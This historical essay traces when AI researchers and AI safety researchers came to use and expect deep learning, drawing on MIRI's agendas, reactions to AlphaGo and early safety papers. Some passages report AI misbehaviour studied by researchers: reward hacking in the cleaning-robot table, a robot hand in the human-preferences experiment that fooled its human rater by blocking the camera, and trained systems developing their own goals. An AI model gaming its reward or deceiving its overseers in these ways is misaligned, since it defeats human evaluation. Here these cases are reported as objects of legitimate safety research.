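Marcus and Darwiche wrote because they disagreed with the prevailing enthusiasm for deep learning, so their essays can't show how common their views were. Darwiche says his audiences were mostly comfortable with his remarks, but they included some lawyers, and people who attend a talk on the limits of deep learning are not a random sample of AI researchers.

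### How deep learning researchers replied

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton give the most general answer in their prologue, where they write that "with enough computation and enough data, learning beats programming" for complicated tasks in which a system has to combine many unreliable clues. Their reasoning was much like gwern's argument about general methods and scale. Their answer is a bet that the failures Marcus and others listed would shrink as the networks grew, and it doesn't address whether a network understands anything.

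Darwiche reports several objections to his talks. A few listeners complained that he had left out advances in training networks, such as dropout. He answered that these were better statistical techniques for fitting functions, which his account already included. Someone else said that no animal could play Go, a reference to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had beaten the world's best players. Darwiche replied that AlphaGo was not simply a neural network, because it also used decades-old methods to search through possible moves.

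At a deep learning workshop in March 2017, a participant objected that deep networks learn a representation of their subject rather than just a function, because researchers choose a network's structure to suit the task. Darwiche thought that choosing the structure only narrowed the range of functions the network could learn. If training can produce something like a map inside the network, the comparison with a list of turns fails, and there is no obvious limit to the new situations the network could handle.

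Some deep learning researchers had doubts in 2017. Marcus quotes François Chollet of Google, who thought vision and speech had reached diminishing returns. Hinton told the news site Axios that he was "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation, which he had helped to popularise, because it relied heavily on labelled data. He suggested that progress would probably require entirely new methods. Hinton presumably still expected some kind of neural network to succeed, so he had accepted deep learning in both senses. But if even he doubted that existing methods were enough, many people less committed to them must have doubted it too.

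### Which predictions have failed

By late 2026, language models (deep networks trained on enormous amounts of text) had overturned many of these predictions.

| Objection or prediction | Made by | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning may be approaching a wall | Marcus | Failed |
| Networks can't learn a new concept from a verbal definition | Marcus | Failed: a model can use an invented word after reading one definition |
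| No training set can show how to free a rope from a bicycle's spokes | Marcus | Failed: models give sensible advice on everyday problems |
| Translation systems would fail the tests of early researchers | Darwiche | Failed for widely spoken languages |
| Networks may be unable to pass a middle school science test | Darwiche | Failed |
| Networks' answers can't be fully trusted | Marcus | Still true: models make mistakes on some questions that people find easy |
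| Nobody can readily explain why a network gave its answer | Both | Mostly still true |

Marcus discussed a method close to the one that proved him wrong, a proposal to train networks to predict the next frame of a video. The video itself supplies the right answer, so nobody has to label anything. He found this useful but didn't see it as progress towards open-ended reasoning. Language models learn mainly in the same way, by predicting the next word. This also removed the dependence on labelled data that had worried Hinton, and developers still train the models with backpropagation.

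Marcus's principle that networks do badly outside their training data may still be roughly right. But models are now trained on a large part of everything people have written, so far fewer questions are unlike anything in their training data. Marcus had considered widening the training data, but thought it would help more with images than with language.

Darwiche was more careful. He asked whether the functions behind harder mental tasks were simple enough for people to fit with the data and computers of the next ten or twenty years, and said that nobody could yet know. People did this for many of the tasks he had in mind in less than ten years. He has been right so far about explanation, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to check whether a model is safe.

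The weaknesses the two critics described were real in 2018, and other researchers had measured them, so their failed predictions don't show that they were careless. Their essays show that well-informed AI researchers could reject deep learning as a route to general AI five years after AlexNet.

### Adding a network without changing one's mind

Neither critic wanted to abandon deep learning. Marcus called it a power screwdriver in a world that also needs hammers and wrenches, and proposed joining networks, which are good at perception, to symbolic systems, which are good at abstract reasoning. Others on the model-based side of AI made similar proposals. *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* (Geffner, 2018) compares learning systems to fast, intuitive thought, and solvers, programs that work out the answer to any problem stated in a certain form, to slow, deliberate thought. It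 concludes that robust general AI requires a bridge between the two.

*On the Relative Expressiveness of Bayesian and Neural Networks* (2018) concedes more. It uses Darwiche's distinction between models and functions, and accepts that neural networks had outperformed Bayesian networks at computing functions from data, even though people can build background knowledge into a Bayesian network. Its stated aim is still to help combine the two approaches.

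Whether such researchers had accepted deep learning depends on what counts as acceptance. Suppose a planning researcher builds a robot that uses a neural network to recognise the objects in a room and a hand-written planner to decide what to do with them. The researcher has accepted deep learning in use. But if they think the planner is the part that matters for general AI, they have not accepted it in expectation. Counting every paper of this kind as an adoption would make symbolic AI look much quicker to accept deep learning than counting only researchers who changed their minds.

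A young researcher told Darwiche that a leading vision conference would no longer publish a paper without a deep learning component, "which is kind of depressing". Darwiche called this being bullied by success, and thought it had happened before, when expert systems were fashionable in the 1980s and again when probability displaced logic. Another young researcher told him that specialists in support vector machines had treated other approaches the same way when their own method was dominant.

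Hybrid systems also make it harder to decide who was right. Many AI systems in 2026 write and run ordinary computer programs, or send proofs to software that checks every step by logic. Marcus could fairly describe these programs and proof checkers as symbolic parts. But the neural network has learned most of the knowledge in these systems and controls when the symbolic tools are used, so the two are not the equal partners he seems to have had in mind.

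### Expectations in 2025

Even after language models became famous, 76% of the AI researchers in one survey thought that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce general AI, as The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports. More than 60% also said symbolic AI would have a role in any system that comes close to human-like reasoning. Francesca Rossi, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), led the survey, and the AAAI presented the results at its 2025 meeting. Hundreds of people took part, according to RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI*.

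If the threshold of half applies to what researchers expect as well as what they use, and if believing in scaling counts as acceptance, these researchers had still not accepted deep learning more than twelve years after AlexNet. Language researchers had adopted it in their own work about a decade earlier, and vision researchers before that.

But the survey's question was narrower than the definition of acceptance in expectation. Someone could think that scaling would fail and still expect a new kind of neural network to succeed, as Hinton apparently did in 2017. If about a third of the doubters thought this, a majority of respondents had accepted deep learning in expectation. The answers on symbolic AI make that less likely but don't rule it out, because a researcher can expect symbolic methods to help and still think that neural networks will contribute most. AAAI's membership may also lean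 towards doubt, since the association covers all of AI, including the symbolic research that deep learning displaced.

The twelve-year figure is therefore too uncertain to use as a measured lag. It is much safer to assume a delay of several years between researchers using deep learning and expecting it to be enough. By 2017 it was hard to publish a vision paper without deep learning, yet in 2025 three quarters of the AAAI respondents still doubted that more of the same methods would be enough.

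## Dated papers and statements from AI safety researchers

Safety researchers took up machine learning as a research subject in 2016 and 2017, judging by their dated papers and plans. It is much harder to say when most of them came to expect deep learning to lead to general AI, because few wrote down a forecast and there are few records from the years in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, their most influential theorist, changed his mind.

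### Doubts about both camps before AlexNet

MIRI started in 2000, as the Singularity Institute, with a plan to build general AI itself. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a satirical forum essay, reproduces an October 2000 page from the institute's website. On that page, the staff denied that "general intelligence will appear if we simply add enough data or computing power". They planned to study each subsystem of human intelligence until they had a complete blueprint for a mind, and guessed that their AI would surpass humans around 2008 or 2010. Scaling up neural networks is close to the approach they rejected, though nobody in 2000 had enough computing power to try it properly.

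Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, rejected both symbolic AI and the neural networks of the time in his November 2008 essay "Logical or Connectionist AI?". He wrote that the usual symbolic systems would not produce general intelligence "even if you run them on a computer the size of the moon". He also complained that people were still presenting neural networks as revolutionary, although the networks had been failing to produce real AI for thirty years.

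He evidently had doubts about neural networks themselves as well as their marketing, since he called himself "no fan of neurons" in the comments under the essay. He expected AI to reach its milestones by an approach that was neither symbolic nor based on neural networks. Some readers think he was attacking only the marketing, and he did write that thirty years without success did not justify any particular conclusion.

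Yudkowsky gave a different reason for avoiding neural networks in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a book chapter from the same year. He said that their users could not see how they made decisions, and that nobody could easily make them transparent. The Friendly AI he imagined would rewrite itself many times and have to preserve its goal exactly each time. He feared that researchers would end up with powerful, mature methods that could produce an unfriendly AI but not a friendly one, and would then have to redo three decades of work. This fear suggests that he did not rule out neural networks becoming powerful.

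The chapter also includes a story about a neural network that US Army researchers supposedly trained to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs of forests. It did well on photographs they had held back, but failed on the Pentagon's own. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The essayist gwern later looked for the story's origin and concluded that it was probably a legend. This kind of failure does happen, though. Marcus's small networks went wrong in a similar way after training only on even numbers.

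Yudkowsky used the story to criticise a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to train machines to recognise happiness in human faces and voices and then make human happiness their goal. Yudkowsky thought a superintelligent machine trained on pictures of smiles might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Safety researchers had therefore read a warning about trained networks four years before AlexNet, but nobody at the institute ran experiments on the problem.

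### Research that assumed no particular method

In August 2013, ten months after AlexNet's victory, MIRI's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, wrote a post called "Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems". He summarised a common view that many of AI's most useful methods are among the hardest to inspect, and that logic-based systems are usually more transparent than statistical ones. He treated this as a starting point for further questions and did not forecast which method would lead to general AI.

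In December 2014, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein set out MIRI's technical agenda in "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests". Among other problems, they asked how an agent should reason about a world it is part of, how confident it should be in a mathematical claim it has not proved, and how it can trust a successor more intelligent than it is. They also wanted agents that would accept correction from their programmers and learn what people value.

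They assumed that a general AI would have to reason and make decisions, and that questions about how it should do so would arise however people built it. Soares explained the approach in 2015 with an example from chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer with unlimited time could play perfectly, decades before any computer could beat the world champion. Soares thought that safety researchers did not yet have even an impractical solution like Shannon's.

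The agenda is therefore poor evidence that MIRI expected symbolic AI to win, but good evidence that AI safety research made little use of deep learning. It was the most prominent technical plan in AI safety two years after AlexNet, and almost none of the work it proposed involved neural networks.

A few people were already interested in both AI safety and deep learning. One of them, a recent graduate, took Hinton's online course on neural networks in late 2012. He had thought general AI was probably at least a century away, but by his own account, the recent results led him to change his estimate to a couple of decades. In 2013 he joined Yoshua Bengio's deep learning group at the University of Montreal, partly to find out whether the experts had good reasons not to worry about human extinction. Most of them had hardly thought about it. When he told colleagues over drinks that a superhuman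 AI would "eat the earth", they looked at him as though he were crazy.

Part of this account comes from an old email he wrote to the research group, probably in early 2015, saying he agreed more with the "alarmists" than with their critics. It started a thread of 66 replies, 11 of them from Bengio, who thought at the time that these fears came from reading too much science fiction. A commenter on *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* remembers Bengio responding similarly at a Canadian AI conference in 2014. When asked about friendly AI, Bengio jokingly asked whether the questioner was a journalist, then said such worries were a very long way off.

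The deep learning specialists best placed to tell safety researchers that neural networks might lead to general AI mostly did not expect general AI soon. A safety theorist who asked them for advice in 2014 could easily have concluded that there was plenty of time for mathematical work.

### Reactions to AlphaGo

In January 2016 DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, the European Go champion, by five games to none. Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook almost immediately that this was a sign that general AI might be near, unlike Deep Blue's victory at chess or self-driving cars. He had already told people privately that unusually fast progress at Go by a neural algorithm would be a warning.

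He added that AlphaGo's success did not mean that deep learning in particular would be the decisive algorithm. He was alarmed because the success suggested that human intelligence is not all that complicated, and that existing algorithms had already found some of its foundations. This is the most useful dated evidence of his expectations in the mid-2010s. His views had changed a lot since 2008, but he had not accepted deep learning as the most likely route to general AI.

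In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, four games to one. Most comments in a LessWrong discussion of the match were about Go, but one reader wrote that Yudkowsky had probably been wrong "to bet against" neural networks and asked whether MIRI should rethink its approach.

One commenter replied that MIRI had always been at a disadvantage, because it had to choose a design that it could predictably make friendly, while its competitors could choose whatever was most capable. For this reason, the commenter had opposed MIRI doing AI research in the first place. The only other approach they knew of that anyone had developed in any detail was Paul Christiano's, which was meant to work with almost any underlying technology. The commenter was sceptical of that too.

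Another reader thought Yudkowsky's dislike of neural networks was a matter of taste, picked up from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, a champion of Bayesian probability who found them unprincipled and inelegant. Many machine learning researchers had the same objection before 2012. The reader thought AI developers should use whatever works, even if it is messy. Someone replied that this was a bizarre thing for anyone who cared about safety to say, because it amounted to calling for the rapid creation of an AI that nobody could prove harmless.

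A third reader compared MIRI to someone who studies nuclear safety but not nuclear physics, and so won't be the first to learn of surprises in the technology. Another commenter pointed out that doing AI research would have helped MIRI only if it could have done it well and without taking too much away from its safety work.

Not everybody thought AlphaGo was much of a victory for neural networks. One commenter expected networks to do the "complex but boring" parts of a future AI, such as recognising images. The commenter also noted, as Darwiche later did, that DeepMind had combined several techniques. AlphaGo had also learned at first from games between human players. But Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said during the match that the company hoped to let the program learn entirely from playing itself. DeepMind had done this by October 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, which was stronger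 than any earlier version.

In response to AlphaGo Zero, Yudkowsky wrote that he would not have predicted the original AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its improvement. He did not think this counted against his broader view of AI, because progress had been even more abrupt than he had argued it would be.

### The turn to machine learning

In May 2016 Jessica Taylor announced that she, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, half of MIRI's research team, would spend most of the next year or more on a new agenda about machine learning. MIRI's other researchers would continue with the 2014 agenda. The announcement came less than two months after AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, but the team may well have been discussing the new agenda before the match.

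Taylor, Yudkowsky, LaVictoire and Critch published the new agenda in July as "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems". It covers eight problems. One is how to build a system that detects when its training examples fit more than one rule, which would have helped with the tanks. Such a system would detect that its photographs fit both a rule about tanks and a rule about clouds, and would request a picture of a tank in the sun. Another problem is how to make a system pursue a goal without going to extremes.

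MIRI explained that the new agenda would be more useful if advanced AI came fairly soon and descended fairly directly from existing machine learning methods, while the usefulness of the old one depended less on when and how advanced AI came. MIRI was preparing for the possibility that existing methods would lead to general AI, but did not say this was the most likely outcome. MIRI also continued to produce results under the old agenda. That September, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published "Logical Induction", which describes a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims that does not involve neural networks.

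In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the year's most influential document on AI safety. They used an imaginary cleaning robot to explain five kinds of accident.

| Problem | What the cleaning robot might do |
|---|---|
| Side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the fastest way across the room |
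| Reward hacking | Switch off its own vision so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Make mistakes because people can't check its work often enough |
| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | Use habits learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

The tank story is an example of the last problem. Amodei and his colleagues suggested experiments on each problem that researchers could run with existing learning systems. They argued that such accidents could be usefully discussed without imagining a superintelligence. The paper is about the use of learning systems and makes no forecast about which methods would lead to general AI. A machine learning researcher could work on every problem in it while believing that general AI was centuries away.

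Christiano wrote in "Prosaic AI Alignment" in November 2016 that a large neural network could plausibly reproduce the quick, intuitive part of human thought. The network might then reach human level if it were combined with simple mechanisms for memory and attention and trained by trial and error. If so, he argued, safety researchers already knew roughly what the dangerous system would look like and could not claim that it was too early to do useful work. They would not necessarily learn anything while building it that made it easier to control.

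A one in five chance that existing methods would produce general AI could justify a large research effort if hardly anybody was making one, so he did not need to believe this was the most likely outcome.

Experiments followed within a year. In June 2017 Christiano, Jan Leike, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences". They wanted to train a network to do things that people can recognise but can't easily define, such as a backflip. The network controlled a simulated robot, and a person watched pairs of video clips a second or two long and chose the better one each time. A second network learned to predict these choices by giving every moment of a clip a score. If R₁ and R₂ are the total scores of two clips, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is

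P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (June 2017) describes a method that trains two neural networks. The first learns by trial and error to earn high scores. The second assigns those scores, and is trained until its predictions match a person's choices between pairs of video clips. If two clips have equal total scores, each has an even chance of being chosen, while a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring clip a 73% chance. With this method, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

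The method also failed in one task, in which a robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only looked to the person as if it was holding the object. Yudkowsky had illustrated this sort of problem in 2008 with a story that probably never happened. Now other people could study it in a real network. Developers later used descendants of this method to train language models such as ChatGPT.

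### Did MIRI miss deep learning or decide against it?

A member of MIRI later gave two reasons why it had done so little with deep learning. The first was that Yudkowsky did not predict its success and expected other methods to reach milestones such as Go. The second was that MIRI thought neural networks were too hard to make safe, so it deliberately looked for kinds of AI that would be easier to make safe. MIRI expected this search to fail but thought it was worth trying.

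Documents from the time support the claim that Yudkowsky did not foresee deep learning's success. He doubted neural networks in 2008, and in 2017 he admitted losing money on AlphaGo. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, says in the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* that some of Yudkowsky's guesses about methods were wrong, though he thinks those guesses never mattered to the argument about risk. Clara Collier writes in a critical book review, quoted in the same discussion, that Yudkowsky has admitted his scepticism was a mistake.

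The evidence that MIRI chose to look for safer alternatives is strong for later years. In November 2018 Soares announced that MIRI was seeking new foundations for AI "as an alternative to gradient-descent-style machine learning", which includes deep learning. He wanted methods that were as widely useful but designed from the start to be transparent and easy to align, and he did not expect them to be faster or cheaper than existing ones. MIRI kept most of this work secret, and by the end of 2020 its leaders thought the work had made too little progress to continue in the same way.

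This explanation is weaker for 2012 to 2015. Yudkowsky had objected to the opacity of neural networks in 2008, and Muehlhauser raised the subject again in 2013, so MIRI did not invent the objection afterwards. But the 2013 plan gives other reasons for doing mathematics, and the 2014 agenda is about reasoning in general and does not propose a safer alternative to neural networks. No document from those years shows MIRI judging that deep learning would probably win and choosing an alternative for that reason.

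The two explanations are also connected, because it is easier to justify working on an alternative if you doubt that deep learning will win. Suppose deep learning leads to general AI with probability p. Let a be the chance that a research programme on deep learning makes it safe if it wins, and b the chance that a programme on alternatives makes one of them safe if an alternative wins. Leaving aside any effect the research has on which method wins, working on alternatives is better when

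(1 − p) × b > p × a, or b / a > p / (1 − p)

If p is 20%, alternatives are the better choice if they are more than a quarter as easy to make safe as deep learning. If p is 80%, they have to be more than four times as easy. MIRI's researchers thought neural networks were extraordinarily hard to make safe, so they might have accepted that alternatives were four times as easy. But someone who underestimated deep learning in 2013 would have found the decision much easier than it should have been. Yudkowsky's failure to foresee deep learning therefore probably explains most of MIRI's inactivity before 2016, and a deliberate choice explains more of it afterwards.

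### A recollection that its owner withdrew

Critics have also claimed that Yudkowsky favoured symbolic AI until late in the decade, but the history of this claim shows the risk of relying on memory. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a forum writer criticised him for moving from symbolic AI to deep learning without explaining why. The writer said that in about 2015 or 2016 Yudkowsky still thought symbolic AI was more likely to lead to general AI, and that he had said in a Facebook group that deep learning was not the "royal road" to it.

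Another commenter replied that this appeared to be made up, and quoted the 2008 sentence about a computer the size of the moon. The writer stood by the memory, and suggested that Yudkowsky might have distinguished symbolic AI from the old-fashioned kind he had dismissed, or might have changed his mind since 2008. A reader then asked to see the Facebook post.

On 18 January 2026 the writer added a correction after finding the old Facebook comments, which were from around 2016 to 2018 and included some by Rob Bensinger of MIRI. The writer had "misremembered some important details" of both exchanges and asked readers to treat the earlier account as unreliable. The comments do not support the story as first told, so it is not good evidence that Yudkowsky favoured symbolic AI.

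The story had also become more definite with each telling. An older question on LessWrong, apparently by the same person, describes reading a Facebook discussion some time between 2014 and 2017. The questioner thought that Yudkowsky had leaned towards symbolic AI, but remembered that part "less clearly". In later posts, the writer said that he or she had talked to Yudkowsky personally, that Yudkowsky had "specifically" rejected deep learning, and that the memory was vivid. One post dated the conversation to 2015 or 2016 and another to around 2017.

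The 2008 text could not have settled the matter, since people can change their minds in eight years. Yudkowsky's post about AlphaGo is much closer in time, and it makes the first half of the recollection believable, because in January 2016 he did doubt that deep learning in particular would be the decisive method. But the post contains nothing in favour of symbolic AI. Somebody who remembered the doubt years later could easily have added a preference for symbolic AI, since people usually contrast it with neural networks, even though Yudkowsky had rejected both.

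Other memories in this history deserve similar caution. A commenter heard from somebody who had worked at MIRI that AlphaGo surprised Yudkowsky. That would be weak evidence by itself, but Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that he lost money on AlphaGo. The Montreal student's story of the conversation over drinks has no such support, although his email confirms what he believed roughly a year later.

### Adoption dates for safety research

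The main documents divide fairly cleanly into those about use and those about expectation.

| Date | Document | Use of deep learning | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Yudkowsky's essay and chapter | Discussion only | Doubts about both networks and symbolic AI |
| December 2014 | MIRI's technical agenda | None | No forecast |
| January 2016 | Yudkowsky on AlphaGo | None | A warning sign, but deep learning may not be the decisive method |
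| June 2016 | "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" | Proposes experiments | No forecast |
| July 2016 | MIRI's machine learning agenda | Studies learning systems in theory | Prepares for general AI from existing methods |
| November 2016 | "Prosaic AI Alignment" | Argues for studying it | General AI from existing methods is plausible |
| June 2017 | Human preferences paper | Trains networks | No forecast |
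| November 2018 | MIRI's new research directions | Seeks an alternative | No forecast |

A count of papers would date safety researchers' use of deep learning better than a list of prominent documents. The nearest thing to such a count is a 2020 bibliography by Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel, which counts safety papers by year and separates technical work from strategy. But it doesn't sort the technical papers by whether they use or study deep learning, and its coverage is best from 2016 on, when the shift to deep learning was already under way.

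The staff numbers for the end of 2016, seven research fellows at MIRI and about three and a half full-time safety researchers at DeepMind, give a rough substitute. If the three people on MIRI's machine learning agenda count as studying deep learning, and so does everybody at DeepMind, the share is

(3 + 3.5) / (7 + 3.5) ≈ 62%

The share falls to 33% if MIRI's three are left out because their work was theoretical and covered every kind of learning system. Counting everybody at DeepMind is also generous, since Laurent Orseau of DeepMind spent part of 2016 on a mathematical paper about agents that don't resist interruption. But the calculation leaves out OpenAI and the universities, where safety researchers mostly worked on machine learning. Those groups grew in 2017, while Taylor left MIRI and its machine learning agenda lapsed.

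Safety research adopted deep learning in practice in 2016 if theoretical study of learning systems counts, or in 2017 if adoption requires experiments on networks. An earlier date is very unlikely, because MIRI and FHI did almost all safety research in 2014 and neither had a programme on deep learning.

The evidence gives only a range of dates for when AI safety researchers came to expect deep learning to lead to general AI. Legg was backing deep learning as a route to general AI years before most of the community, and the student in Montreal had accepted the idea by 2013. Christiano called it plausible in 2016. By June 2019, Garrabrant of MIRI and four co-authors had published "Risks from Learned Optimization", which applied MIRI's style of theory to machine learning and discussed trained systems that develop goals of their own. In September 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, the largest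 funder of AI safety, circulated a long draft forecast of when AI would transform the world, based on how much computing power it would take to train a large enough neural network.

Yudkowsky was among the last to accept deep learning. In June 2022 he published a list of reasons to expect disaster, many of which concern systems trained by gradient descent. In a 2023 talk he guessed that superhuman AI would take at most two more breakthroughs as big as the transformer, the network design behind language models.

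Nobody polled safety researchers on this question in those years, so the date by which half of them expected deep learning to lead to general AI can only be estimated from the statements of a few individuals. It was probably between 2017 and 2020. Christiano's essay argued in 2016 for taking the possibility seriously, which suggests that most of his readers didn't yet expect it. By 2020, a major funder could base its main forecast on it. Giving Yudkowsky's opinion more weight than other people's would make the date later, perhaps as late as 2022.

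## Comparing the delays, and whether AI research is a fair standard

Safety researchers took up deep learning three to five years after the leading vision and speech groups, and at about the same time as translation researchers. The three-to-five-year figure depends heavily on the starting date chosen. Safety researchers probably came to expect general AI from deep learning earlier than most AI researchers did, but this reflects well on them only if AI research is a fair standard for people whose job was to look ahead.

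### The lags side by side

The table gives each field's lag in years from that field's own signal date, except for safety research and AI as a whole, whose lags both start from ImageNet.

| Field | Signal date | Adoption in use | Lag in use | Adoption in expectation | Lag in expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision (ImageNet entrants) | 2012 | 2013 | 1 | No data | No data |
| Speech (leading laboratories) | 2011 | 2012 | 1 | No data | No data |
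| Language (ACL papers) | 2011 or 2012 | About 2015 | 3–4 | No data | No data |
| Translation (contest entrants) | 2014 | 2016 or 2017 | 2–3 | No data | No data |
| Symbolic AI | None | No data | No data | No data | No data |
| AI research as a whole | 2012 | No data | No data | Perhaps not by 2025 | Perhaps over 12 |
| AI safety | 2012 | 2016 or 2017 | 4–5 | 2017–2020 | 5–8 |

Neither the start nor the end of symbolic AI's delay can be dated, because its share of papers was falling before deep learning rose, and its researchers had no shared test on which a neural network could beat a logic-based program. AlphaGo might have shown them that deep learning worked, but it was only partly a neural network.

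The table compares the leaders of some fields with the ordinary members of another, which makes safety research look worse than it should. Contest entrants and the speech groups at Microsoft and Google were among the quickest in their fields to adopt deep learning, and the language date is only the year neural networks became the most-named algorithm. The safety date comes from a rough count of everybody at the two largest groups. Established machine learning researchers who ignored deep learning saw no citation penalty for several years after 2012. Many of them may have switched no earlier than safety researchers did, but nobody has counted how many.

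Even the signal date for vision is open to argument. Dotan and Milli (2020) point out in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* that Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland won four computer vision contests with deep networks between May 2011 and September 2012. Few people outside those contests took much notice. If the first win should have been enough, the vision lag doubles to two years. Dotan and Milli think ImageNet had more effect partly because its much larger size persuaded researchers that bigger datasets and more computing power would bring further progress.

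### Three starting dates for safety research

ImageNet was a contest in naming objects, and a safety theorist could reasonably have wanted to see a network do something more like pursuing a goal. DeepMind described such a network in December 2013. It had learned to play seven Atari video games from the screen pixels and the score, and it beat earlier learning programs at six of the games and an expert human player at three. In February 2015 DeepMind extended the method to 49 games with the same network design, and it reached more than 75% of a professional games tester's score on 29 of them.

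The next table recalculates the safety lag from each possible signal and ranks it against the other fields' lags from their own signals.

| Start | Safety lag in use | Rank in use | Safety lag in expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 2012 | 4–5 | Slowest, or level with language | 5–8 |
| First Atari result, 2013 | 3–4 | About level with language | 4–7 |
| Second Atari result, 2015 | 1–2 | Between vision and translation | 2–5 |
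| AlphaGo, 2016 | 0–1 | Fastest, or level with vision and speech | 1–4 |

Safety research can therefore come first or last depending on the year from which each field's delay is measured. If every delay is measured from 2012, speech has a delay of zero, vision one year, and language three years, while translation and safety tie at four or five.

AlphaGo is the least defensible point from which to measure the delay. It visibly alarmed Yudkowsky, and measuring each group's delay from the result that finally moved it would make every group seem to have responded at once. The second Atari result also seems too late, since the first was already public and Google had bought DeepMind the month after the first appeared.

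The fairest starting date for measuring acceptance in use is probably 2013. A program that plays Atari games chooses actions to earn points, so researchers could use it to study what happens when the points poorly describe what people want. They did so in the 2017 experiments on learning from human preferences, which used Atari games as well as simulated robots. Counting from 2013, safety research took three or four years, about as long as language research and much longer than the leading vision groups.

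For acceptance in expectation, 2012 is still the better starting point, because anyone forecasting general AI had reason to pay attention to a sudden advance in vision. It is hard to say whether the resulting lag of five to eight years is long, because there is little to compare it with. Most experts did not pick neural networks in Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013, and most respondents to the 2025 AAAI survey doubted that scaling would be enough. The two surveys had different questions and different respondents, so they can't show when, or whether, a majority of the field accepted deep learning in this sense. But they contain no sign that AI researchers as a whole did so before safety researchers.

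### The case that nearly everyone was late

In 2023 Gwern gave perhaps the most forceful version of the defence, in reply to a question about when Yudkowsky had changed his mind. Gwern had been interested in neural networks in 2008, reasoning that human brains are neural networks and so some network must be capable of general intelligence. But the results at the time were very unimpressive. Even Schmidhuber, who promoted his own laboratory's work enthusiastically, had little better to show than winning a contest on handwritten digits. Gwern concluded that "everyone except Shane Legg was wrong" about deep learning's prospects and timing, including Gwern.

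Gwern didn't think Legg had been entirely right either. Legg expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s, partly because he projected the growth of computing power and partly because new discoveries about the brain excited him. Gwern thinks the projection held up well, but that DeepMind has forgotten or abandoned most of the research those discoveries inspired. On this account, the one person who got the timing right was partly lucky, and it would be harsh to blame others for not being as lucky.

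Some people who worked professionally on deep learning also misjudged it. Gwern thought that Google merged Google Brain, one of its two main AI laboratories, into DeepMind in 2023 because Brain had failed to see how far scaling would go. He also criticised Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, for apparently believing in 2013 that neural networks would be easy to confine to answering questions.

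"Everyone except Shane Legg" is an exaggeration, as gwern's other writing shows. In an earlier discussion he said that deep learning had been easy to predict for anyone who believed, like Schmidhuber, the roboticist Hans Moravec, Ilya Sutskever and a few others, that networks would start to work once computers were powerful enough. He called this theory extreme and fringe, and said the surprising thing was that it had turned out to be correct. Moravec had written in the late 1990s that computers suitable for humanlike robots would appear in the 2020s.

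So a correct forecast was in print, and safety researchers had easy access to it. Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* was well known among them, and Yudkowsky later criticised it for predicting general AI by 2010. Other readers say Yudkowsky misread the book, since the relevant chapter puts human equivalence forty years away, in about 2028. Most AI researchers also ignored Moravec, which supports the claim that the error was widespread. But safety researchers, unlike most AI researchers, had a particular need to read forecasts of general AI.

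Clara Collier partly agrees with the defence in *More Was Possible*, her 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. She writes that Yudkowsky saw little potential in deep learning, "like mainstream AI researchers at the time". Her agreement counts for more because she is a critic of MIRI, but she gives no evidence about the mainstream researchers. The counts of algorithms named at ACL and the vision reviewers' rejection of LeCun's paper support her claim about them.

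### The case that safety researchers were slower

Collier adds that Yudkowsky remained highly sceptical of neural networks "for years". This is her more damaging claim, because a mistake that everybody makes at first is easier to excuse than one that a person keeps making after others have stopped.

Some members of the community agree with her. One wrote that he and other rationalists (the wider circle around LessWrong) had been "blindsided" by deep learning. He said they had expected intelligence to require symbolic reasoning, and had concentrated on explicit goals and formal decision theory. Another reader complained in 2020 that much safety work looked as if it would help make a hypothetical kind of AI safe, rather than the kind people were building. Both were writing in hindsight, and the first may have been too harsh, since Yudkowsky, for one, had rejected the usual symbolic systems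 in 2008. But the complaint about hypothetical AI fits documents from the time well. MIRI's 2014 agenda, for example, contained almost nothing about trained networks.

In 2022 Dan Hendrycks, then finishing a doctorate in machine learning at Berkeley, and Thomas Woodside made the more specific criticism that until fairly recently the safety community had put a very large fraction of its resources into reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. A few early safety researchers had thought it the most promising route to general AI. People who wanted to work on other kinds of deep learning were told that they should use reinforcement learning problems anyway, because these were "strictly more general". Meanwhile, most machine learning researchers were working on networks that learn from fixed collections of images or text, and this work led to language models.

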